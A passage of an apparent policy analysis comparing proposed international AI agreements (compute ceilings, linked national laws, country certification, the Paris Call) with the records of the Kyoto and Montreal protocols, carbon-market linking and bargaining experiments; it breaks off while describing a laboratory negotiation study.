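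Without the €15 loss, a selfish student would buy nothing, because a counter costs at least 10 cents and returns only 5 cents to its buyer, even though a cheap one earns the whole group 50 cents. With the loss, buying her share is in her own interest if the other nine students buy 15 counters each. She can then bring the total to 150 by buying ten cheap counters and five expensive ones for €6. If she buys none, she saves the €6 but gives up €0.75 in payouts and loses €15.

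In other groups, a spinning wheel set the line somewhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Each counter beyond the first 100 cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. With the ordinary payout of 5 cents, a student who spent €1 on a counter got 20 cents back, while the group as a whole got €2. The group would have done best to buy all 200, but each student did best by leaving the expensive counters to the others.

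When the students knew the line was at 150, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster, and in each of the other two a single student bought far fewer counters than promised. When they knew the line but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When they did not know the line, groups bought fewer than 80 counters on average, about half of what their members had pledged. Disaster was certain for 16 of these 20 groups. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

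On this evidence, governments could disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be and still cooperate, as long as they agreed on where the threshold was. But they would have to agree very closely. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Four groups in ten succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, and none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

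In a later experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six pay into a common fund over ten rounds. When the target was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three groups paid in $120, the average target. Seven did so when they learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132, though with so few groups the improvement could be chance. Only two of those ten groups paid $132, the amount certain to meet the target.

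Estimates of where AI becomes dangerous are nowhere near that precise. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and their uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Fear of crossing the line would therefore probably not be enough to hold an AI agreement together. The MIRI agreement replaces the unknown line with an agreed one and punishes states that cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which used trade restrictions to make staying out cost more than joining. The students faced no such penalties, so the experiments cannot show how well an enforced ceiling would work.

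AI also differs from the experiments in a way that favours a cap. The students' outcome depended on the sum of ten contributions, whereas one training run might be enough to cross the danger threshold. If every other state respected the cap, a state that broke it would create all of the extra risk, and its own people would die too in a human extinction. Scher makes a related point when he calls superintelligence "self-destructive". Unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage, a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. This argument will persuade only governments that doubt their own laboratories could control such a system, because a government that trusts them will expect to gain from building one.

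### What the supporters concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo many benefits of better AI. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but new general models would largely stop improving. Scher puts the market for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion, compared with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's value are different measures, but the AI industry has far more to lose than the makers of those chemicals did.

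The benefits might return if the treaty could end well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending it altogether. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development would be safe, and envisages raising the ceiling in steps. He would also let a state leave at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far, because states are more willing to join a treaty they can leave. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters. That protects the remaining members better, but it would make some governments hesitate to sign.

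They also concede that governments could abuse the system. A state that tracks all chips, AI training and researchers has new ways to control its citizens. They reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to build a controllable superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold unrivalled power. As safeguards, they propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their reply works only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, because if it is not, the agreement would give governments these powers without preventing anything.

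Algorithmic progress would quickly weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The table applies that rate to a training run of 10²⁴ operations and uses their figure for the speed of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that owners would not have to register.

| Years after the ceiling is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
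|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months after the fourth year, the run would need fewer than 10²² operations and therefore no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

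Miotti would respond by lowering the thresholds every year, which would eventually bring ordinary computers under the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that, so they would restrict research. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but Scher calls checking compliance with the ban one of the weak points of the plan. A few people working on a different approach to AI might need only commonly available hardware.

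AI systems that do AI research make a compute cap harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up progress toward superintelligence much, so controlling training was enough. They warned that if models could do so, governments would also have to control their use, which would take more intrusive measures. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would probably need those measures.

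Scher and colleagues also say plainly that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they kept that admission when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and offer the six stages as a way to begin before then. The sister draft, by contrast, advises against smaller first steps, such as measures that only keep open the option of a later halt, because its writers think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that MIRI's governance team is working on proposals for governments that want to start smaller anyway.

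## The case for linking national rules from below

Supporters of linking want governments to start small, an approach MIRI advises against in its sister draft. Each country or bloc would pass the AI laws it can pass now, then recognise the permits, levies or safety certificates of others. None would have to wait for worldwide agreement on a levy or compute cap.

Climate diplomacy took this route after 2009, when governments meeting in Copenhagen failed to agree on binding targets to follow those of the Kyoto Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge, replaces it every five years with a new one that should go further, and reports its emissions under common rules. The agreement does not legally require governments to meet their pledges. Kyoto had set no targets for China or India, and the United States never ratified it, but all three joined the Paris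 Agreement.

Governments that choose their own targets tend to choose easy ones. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country kept its pledge, while the Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C. Paris pledges also lack the reciprocity that Cramton and colleagues want in a treaty, because no government's pledge depends on another's. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Linking national rules gives countries with serious laws a reason to go further together, because their firms save money.

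### What linking does

Suppose that firms in countries A and B would each emit 100 tons without a limit, and that in both countries each further ton of cuts costs $1 more than the last. Country A issues permits for 60 tons, so its firms must cut 40 tons and a one-ton permit costs $40. Country B issues permits for 90 tons, so its firms cut 10 tons and a permit costs $10. Once each government accepts the other's permits, firms in A buy from firms in B until the price is $25 in both countries. The two countries must still cut 50 tons in total, but now each cuts 25. Firms in A buy 15 permits for $375, the total cost of the cuts falls from $850 to $625, and each country ends up $112.50 better off.

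If one of the caps is loose, linking raises total emissions. Suppose A still allows 60 tons, while B has issued permits for 50 tons to firms that emit only 40. Without a link, the two countries emit 100 tons. With a link, firms in A buy B's ten spare permits and the total rises to 110. Linking also gives governments a reason to loosen their caps, since B could sell every extra permit it issued and most of the harm would fall on other countries. Careful governments therefore want a say in each other's caps before they link.

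California and Quebec have accepted each other's carbon permits since 2014. Ontario joined them in January 2018 and left within months, after an election. The first Trump administration sued California in 2019 for making the agreement with a foreign government, and lost in the district court the next year. Switzerland linked its carbon market to the EU's in 2020, about nine years after talks began.

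On 20 November 2026, Britain and the EU agreed to link their markets too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2028, after which firms can use permits from either market in both. Britain will keep a separate system but adjust it as EU rules change, and will have some right to help shape those rules. At the time of the deal, a permit cost about £60 ($79) in Britain and €82 ($90) in the EU, according to Reuters' *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026). The link should raise the British price and lower the European one only a little, because the EU market is much larger.

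Britain will also abolish its minimum price at permit auctions. Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) quotes the government as saying that a price floor in only one part of a linked market "would not be practical or desirable". A country that links its system gives up some control over how strict it is.

For Britain, much of the attraction is trade. The deal should exempt £6.5 billion of British exports from the EU's carbon charge on imports, and 40 industry bodies asked for a link in April 2021. Even so, the two markets, which were one until the end of 2020, will have taken seven years to rejoin.

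### What AI laws could share

Several governments now have laws on the most powerful AI models, and most use training compute to decide which developers the laws cover.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
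| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers of advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Much as in California, but report within 72 hours | January 2027 |
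| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, on the California and New York model | Also an independent audit every year, from 2028 | January 2027 |

The American laws show how rules can spread without a treaty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's law has nearly the same text (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), but its fines for repeat violations reach $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. Illinois followed in July 2026 and added the audits. Its governor, JB Pritzker, complained that Congress should have passed a similar law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

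Copying California also weakened New York's bill. The legislature had passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. The remaining fines are tiny compared with the cost of a training run. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion on a model, a $1 million penalty would equal 0.1% of that spending.

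None of these laws sets a price on compute or limits its quantity. A developer may train a model of any size if it does the required testing and reporting. The EU's threshold is ten times the run ceiling in the MIRI agreement, so a run that the agreement would prohibit may be too small to trigger the EU's extra duties. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas if nobody sells the resulting model in Europe.

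Regulators could still recognise one another's documents. A laboratory that had passed its annual audit in Illinois could show the report in Brussels instead of paying for another, and one incident report could go to every government at once. This would save money and might make companies less hostile to regulation, but it would not limit anything. Prices would also behave differently than they do when permit markets are linked. Permit prices of $40 in A and $10 in B meet in between because B has a limited number of permits to sell. The supply of audits is not fixed, so if an audit costs $40 million in A and $10 million in B, and each accepts the other's, every developer can go to B and the price stays at $10 million.

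Recognition therefore depends on whether the two audits are equally strict, which is hard to establish. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. International networks already help countries accept each other's test certificates for ordinary products. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, counts membership in these networks as one sign that a country is ready to cooperate. The networks vouch for the tester's competence, but they do not decide how safe the product must be.

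Two clauses in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) could help link national rules. The first obliges large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a standard that several countries wrote together would reach Californian laboratories without a new law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* notes the second, which lets the state allow developers to follow a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Other governments could use the same wording for foreign rules.

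Governments could agree on a common compute threshold more easily than on how much risk is acceptable. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations brings extra duties in the EU but not in California. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so the gap between the thresholds is smaller than it looks. A common threshold would still miss some powerful models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier abilities below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or using more compute when the system answers questions, which the thresholds do not count.

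### Certifying countries

In the most developed proposal for AI, governments would recognise whole legal systems instead of individual certificates. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that had written them into law and had a regulator able to enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make the plan easier for the United States to accept than the MIRI agreement, under which Chinese inspectors would visit American training runs.

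A similar system already works in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether another country's regulator meets international safety standards, regardless of individual airlines' records. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico reformed its oversight and regained the top rating in 2023.

Trager and colleagues rely on the same kind of pressure. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To be certified, a country would need to have these restrictions in its own law. Punishing a cheat normally hurts the punisher too, so each state hopes another will do it. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit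 that this makes the scheme more brittle, since if one large market left, others could drop the requirement too.

They suggest that countries license developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues treat 10²⁴ as a ceiling, but here developers could exceed it with permission. The organisation could start with a few like-minded states and raise its demands as more joined. Its standards could also include a compute ceiling on training runs or a minimum levy, so certification could be used to implement either of the other two agreements.

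The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in private companies and think military agreements would take longer. National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) repeatedly finds exemptions for defence or national security in the countries it covers.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, is the closest governments have come to linking their AI rules. The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way but do not commit to doing so. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent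 national authorities". Because a standard can be "recognized" rather than established, a government could accept one that another country wrote. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training.

The Call sets no deadlines and no limit or charge on compute. It asks for independent evaluation of models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

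Canada published the first list of signatories, which had six states and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Dutch list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government, China, Google and Meta did not. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the Group of 20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members.

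### The weakest rule and the missing rivals

Mutual recognition can pull countries towards the weakest rules, and shipping is the standard example. Ports generally accept the safety certificates of the country whose flag a ship flies, so owners have an incentive to register where taxes and rules are lightest. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, most of it for foreign owners. AI developers could choose a lenient regulator in the same way, and more easily, because a company can move a training run to another country's data centre without moving its staff. Foreign laboratories with cheaper certificates would then undercut those in stricter countries, whose governments would come under pressure to relax their rules.

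Port states found a partial remedy in 1982, when European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own harbours. They now publish lists that rank flags by their ships' performance. Ships flying a low-ranked flag face more inspections, and the worst can lose access to the ports. Governments that link their AI laws would need a similar right to test a foreign model even if it has a certificate. The "equivalent or stricter" wording in California's law would also help, because it allows recognition only of rules at least as strict as California's.

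The objection that the main rivals stay out is harder to answer. If the danger is a race between American and Chinese laboratories, an agreement among Canada, Norway and Bahrain does little about it. American state laws partly make up for the federal government's absence, since most of the leading American laboratories are in California and all of them want customers in New York. But *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes industry lobbyists pressing Congress to override the states, and a single federal law could do so. Nothing comparable applies to Chinese laboratories that do not need foreign customers. The threat of losing market access is also less effective for software than for aircraft, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published it.

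Supporters reply that every stronger agreement needs institutions that hardly exist yet. A levy needs officials who can measure compute, and a run ceiling needs inspectors who can recognize a training run. Governments now depend on figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent means of checking them in the EU, the United States or Britain. The European carbon market shows how a trial can expose mistakes. Permit prices collapsed in 2006, when governments published the first verified emissions figures and discovered that they had handed out more permits than firms needed. Nordhaus used the collapse as evidence against permits, but governments used the data to set tighter caps for the next period. If states had begun with a world treaty, they would have made the same mistake on a larger scale and had to persuade many more governments before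 correcting it.

Supporters of a cap object most to how long this kind of learning takes. Britain and the EU will need seven years to reconnect two nearly identical markets. If the compute used for frontier training kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 16,000-fold in that time. Scher and colleagues also want governments to begin with smaller steps, but their steps lead to a negotiation over limits, whereas governments that link their laws from below would not have to set any.

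## What national targets achieved under the Kyoto Protocol

At Kyoto in December 1997, governments tried to negotiate a separate emissions limit for each country. Every country that kept its target until the end met it. The problems were how little many of the targets required and which countries had none. Supporters of a common price treat the outcome as their best evidence against quantity limits. By 2015 Weitzman thought the approach had "pretty much broken down", and he blamed the bargaining itself.

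### Targets, trading and penalties

Thirty-eight developed and former communist countries agreed to targets that would together have cut their average greenhouse-gas emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below 1990 levels. Negotiators settled each target separately. The European Union promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, while Australia could emit 8% more than in 1990 and Iceland 10% more. Developing countries had no targets.

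Each country with a target received one allowance for every ton its target permitted, and had to hand in an allowance for each ton it emitted. A country that ran short could buy allowances from another, or pay for projects that cut emissions in developing countries and count the reductions as its own. EU members could also pool their targets, so a member that missed its own target still complied if the group as a whole did.

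According to the UNFCCC, the UN climate body that administers the treaty, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess tons in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. A country that emitted 100 million tons too much would have to make up 130 million. But it would also help negotiate its next target, and could ask for one 130 million tons looser or refuse to accept any. The IPCC (2007), the UN's panel of climate scientists, reported a related objection that a country could put off making up the tons forever. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* lists the lack of real enforcement among the treaty's failures.

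### Who stayed out, and who left

The United States never ratified the protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones in the same period. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001.

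The treaty could take effect only when developed countries with 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, reaching that share required Russia, which ratified in November 2004 after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The treaty came into force in February 2005, more than seven years after the Kyoto conference.

Australia eventually ratified in December 2007, after a change of government, although Weitzman's 2015 article lists it among the countries that did not. Canada ratified in 2002, let its emissions rise far above its target, and announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its environment minister said that complying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the commitment period, and Canada owed nothing. Canada is the only country that ratified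 and then left, although Roger Gordon writes in *Carbon Taxes* that countries which could not comply withdrew rather than pay the penalties.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand met their 2008–2012 targets but declined new ones for 2013 to 2020. The 37 countries that accepted targets for those years produced less than 15% of the world's emissions (Morel and Shishlov, 2014, *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*). The amendment containing these targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

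### Hot air

Heavy industry in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours collapsed along with the Soviet Union. By 1997 these countries emitted about 2.2 billion tons a year less than in 1990, but negotiators still based their targets on 1990. The countries therefore received allowances for far more than they emitted, and critics called the surplus "hot air".

Morel and Shishlov calculate that this surplus equalled 18.5% of the base-year emissions of the 36 countries that stayed in the protocol. Their official target was a 4% cut. If negotiators had started from Eastern Europe's actual 1997 emissions, the same effort would have required a cut of 22.5%.

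Ukraine's surplus for the five years was about 2.6 billion tons. Even after selling some of it, Ukraine had enough left to cover more than five years of its emissions. Estonia, a much smaller country, sold 72.6 million allowances for €388 million to buyers including Austria, Spain and Japanese companies.

A large surplus also gave a government less reason to account honestly for emissions. Countries with targets could earn credits from approved projects, such as destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, but each government decided how much the plants would have emitted without the project. France, which had few allowances to spare, made strict assumptions. Ukraine chose the most generous ones it could, because it ran no risk of missing its own target and could sell the credits. Ukraine lost the right to trade in late 2011 after UN reviewers found gaps in its emissions records, but regained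 it the following year.

Negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997. According to Morel and Shishlov, they expected the United States to buy much of it, which would have made the American target cheaper to meet and sent money to Eastern Europe. When the United States withdrew, the surplus lost its largest likely buyer.

Other countries also obtained favours. Iceland won a rule that let it leave some new industrial plants out of its total, which excluded about 14% of its emissions. Without the rule, it would have had to buy allowances. Australia had been clearing forest on a large scale in 1990, and a clause let countries in that position add the resulting emissions to their baseline. This raised its allowance by nearly 32% of its base-year emissions. Farmers had already slowed the clearing by the time of the conference, so much of that increase was hot air too.

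Governments tried to correct the baselines in Doha in 2012. Ukraine had offered to emit 24% less than in 1990, which would still have allowed it to emit about 80% more than it did in 2008 to 2010. The conference limited each country's new allowances to its recent average emissions. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected and said the decision could make them reconsider taking part.

### Everyone complied

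*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), the first full count based on final data, found that all 36 remaining countries had met their commitments. Nine had emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference by buying allowances or credits. Together, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tons a year less than their combined limit.

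The table uses figures from both studies to show how much of that margin depended on hot air and on which countries took part. It assumes the same emissions in every case, although governments might have cut them further under tighter limits.

| Case | Emissions compared with the combined limit, in billion tons a year |
|---|---|
| What happened | 2.4 below |
| The United States and Canada also take part | 1.4 below |
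| No hot air | 0.2 below |
| No hot air, and the United States and Canada take part | 0.8 above |
| The same, without the special rules for forests and land | 1.2 above |

In practice, the Kyoto Protocol required almost no extra effort from its members as a whole, though it would have required real effort if all the original members had taken part and there had been no surplus allowances ("hot air").

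### What the targets changed

Compliance does not show that the targets reduced emissions, because emissions might have fallen anyway. Economists have to estimate what emissions would have been without Kyoto, and they disagree.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, compared the emissions of 15 Western countries that had targets with those of "synthetic" twins, each a weighted mix of places without targets. Canada's twin, for example, was chosen so that its emissions closely followed Canada's until 2002. If Canada's target had worked, its emissions would then have dropped below the twin's. Almer and Winkler ran each comparison twice, first with a twin made of fairly wealthy countries and then with one made of American states. In the following years, Canada's emissions ranged from 3% below to 3% above those of the twin made of countries,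 and from 5% below to 13% above those of the twin made of states.

To judge whether a gap was more than noise, they repeated the calculation for 19 places that had no target. They counted a gap only if it was larger than all 19 placebo gaps, after allowing for how well each twin had fitted beforehand. Across 15 countries and nine years, only one cut met this standard, in Belgium in 2005. With more than a hundred comparisons, chance could easily produce one. They found no lasting reduction in any country, and choosing 1997 or 2004 as the starting point made little difference. The final version of the study, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

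Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated the effect for the industrialised countries as a group. She concluded that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty. In the Climate Foresight interview *Yes, it was a success*, she said researchers should judge the countries together because a country has little reason to cut emissions unless others do too.

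Pooling the countries can also make a small effect easier to detect. In most of Almer and Winkler's comparisons with other countries, the twin's emissions already differed from the real country's by more than 7% in a typical year before ratification. A true effect of 7% could easily be lost in errors of that size. But they also compared the average of the real countries with the average of the twins, and saw no reduction there either.

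Several other studies found evidence that the targets reduced emissions. Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, matched countries that had targets with similar countries without them and found a significant reduction. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* is one of several earlier studies that put the reduction at 7 to 10%. Almer and Winkler consider those results spurious because emissions in countries without targets were already growing much faster before 1997, so countries with targets would have looked better even if the targets had no effect.

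The most recent study, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026), found lower carbon dioxide emissions after countries ratified Kyoto and no clear effect from the Doha amendment. It adds little on what national targets achieved, because it treats every country as having ratified, which the United States never did, and most countries that ratified had no target to meet.

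According to Michael Grubb, a climate policy specialist at University College London, the EU and Japan emitted at least 20% less in 2008 to 2012 than the central projections drawn up after the Kyoto conference, at a cost of less than 0.1% of their national income. He takes this as evidence that legal commitments matter. But the projections did not account for the financial crisis, which helped to cut developed countries' emissions by 1.5 billion tons a year between 2007 and 2009.

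Ralph Winkler says in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful* that such comparisons cannot be conclusive, since nobody can observe a world without Kyoto. The evidence supports a cut of between zero and about 7% in the 36 countries' emissions. Because those countries produced only 24% of the world's emissions in 2010, even a 7% cut would have reduced the world total by less than 2%. World emissions grew by 37% between 1990 and 2010.

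### Would a price have done better?

The hot air and the special rules for Iceland and Australia support Weitzman's argument that each state bargains for the largest quota it can get. Under a common price, Russia would have had no surplus allowances to sell.

He also described compliance as "at best spotty", which does not match the final data. The countries that failed to limit their emissions had stayed out, left or never had a target. A price treaty would have faced the same problem. The Senate's main complaint was that developing countries would have no obligations, and it would probably have objected to a carbon tax that exempted China and India for the same reason. Neither country was willing to accept a binding commitment in 1997, so neither would have signed a treaty that taxed them.

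Canada could have left a price treaty as easily as it left Kyoto. Almer and Winkler note that the economist Scott Barrett argued in 1998 that Kyoto did little to deter countries from staying out or cheating. The same weakness would have harmed a price treaty. Weitzman himself acknowledged that the Kyoto experience can be interpreted in several ways.

Gordon even sees an advantage in separate targets. Countries with large fossil-fuel industries bear more of the burden of any climate treaty, and negotiators can offer such a country an easier target to win its signature, but a common price has to be the same for everyone. On this view, Russia would not have joined without its hot air, and without Russia the treaty would never have come into force. Supporters of a price would reply that they could pay reluctant countries directly, which would at least make the cost visible. Kyoto is good evidence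 that governments inflate their own quotas, but it gives little reason to think a price would have brought in the United States.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol also sets limits for each country, and its success is evidence against the claim that states cannot keep to negotiated quantities. Its members have cut their production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98% from 1990 levels. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

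The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave all rich countries the same schedule: freeze their use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), at the 1986 level, then halve it over about a decade. Developing countries could follow ten years later, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs. Members then tightened the schedule until it reached zero, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Countries that had used more in 1986 began with larger allowances, but this unfairness mattered much less because every country's allowance would soon fall to zero.

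Governments also had strong reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if nobody else joined, because it would prevent so many skin cancers. The American company Du Pont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was developing substitutes to sell. From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members.

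The United States used a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, introduced in 1990, to help meet its limits, so it combined an international commitment on quantity with a domestic price.

Like CFCs, advanced AI chips have few producers, so a few governments could restrict the supply at its source. The United States already restricts exports of these chips, and a treaty could restrict exports to countries that refused to join, as the Montreal Protocol did.

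However, AI compute has no cheap substitute. When manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, most people noticed no difference in their refrigerators. A hospital, bank or army that reached its compute quota could not buy a harmless equivalent. The closest substitute is a better algorithm, which lets developers build an equally capable system with fewer operations. Unlike the CFC replacements, which removed the danger and made the treaty easier to keep, better algorithms would leave the danger in place and make the quota less useful.

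Under a compute quota, countries would also be arguing over permanent shares, because few people want to reduce the world's computing to zero. A run ceiling and a ban on particular systems are the parts of an AI agreement most like the Montreal Protocol, because each applies the same rule to every state.

### Quotas for compute

Kyoto's negotiators chose 1990 as the baseline year, so no country could still raise its baseline by emitting more. An old baseline would work less well for national compute quotas, because it would go out of date even sooner. But if governments chose a recent or future year, states would buy chips in advance to qualify for a bigger quota.

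Trading surplus allowances could also give more compute to the developers closest to building dangerous systems. A state might negotiate a generous quota for data centres that it never built, then sell the unused part to a laboratory in California or Beijing. When Ukraine sold its surplus emission allowances, the effect on the climate was the same whichever country emitted the extra tons. Governments could forbid sales of compute allowances, but poorer countries would then lose one of their main reasons to sign.

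Developing countries own little AI compute today, but exempting them could leave a growing share of compute outside the agreement's limits. The countries with Kyoto targets in 1997 produced 39% of the world's emissions by 2010, while those that promised cuts for 2013 onwards produced less than 15%. The exempt share of compute could grow faster, since a company can build a data centre in a new country within a few years. American senators would probably object, as they did in 1997, to limits that let other countries expand freely. A delay like the Montreal Protocol's, with a fixed date for joining the limits, would be easier to defend than an open-ended exemption.

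Withdrawal from a compute treaty would harm the other members more than withdrawal from Kyoto did. Canada's exit from Kyoto left the climate slightly worse off but posed no immediate threat to any other country. A state that left a compute treaty could use all its chips for a single training run while its rivals were still keeping to their quotas. To prevent this, the MIRI agreement requires a departing state to disable its large clusters during the notice period, but someone would have to enforce that requirement.

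Growth may be the hardest problem, because governments would have to forecast it years ahead. Negotiators set Kyoto's targets ten years before the period they covered, and in that time emissions per unit of output fell faster than expected. The financial crisis then cut emissions further, which made the limits looser still. Forecasting errors would grow faster for compute. Suppose negotiators set quotas four years ahead and assumed that compute would double each year, so each state could hold 16 times as much as at the start. If demand tripled each year, states would want 81 times as much, and those most affected would press to renegotiate or leave. If demand grew by only 50% each year, they would want about five times as much, and two thirds of every quota would be surplus, or "hot air".

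## What happened when states tried to agree on a common price

No worldwide treaty has yet set a carbon price, so there is none to compare with the Kyoto Protocol's record. The evidence on whether one price is easier to agree on than many quantities comes instead from economists' experiments, mostly with students, and from governments' attempts to agree on a charge for ships' emissions and a minimum tax on company profits.

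### Bargaining in the laboratory

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports the best-known test, with 500 people in Munich. In the main version, the four members of each group started with between 80 and 200 units of play money and could invest part of it in a shared project. Each unit invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to every member, depending on the member's role, for a group total of 2.2. A selfish player would therefore invest nothing, although the group would earn the most by investing 300 units.

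Before investing, the players could join a three-minute negotiation, which took one of three forms. In the first, each player promised an amount she chose herself, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. In the second, which resembles what negotiators attempted at Kyoto, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each player. In the third, each player proposed a single minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all who had joined.

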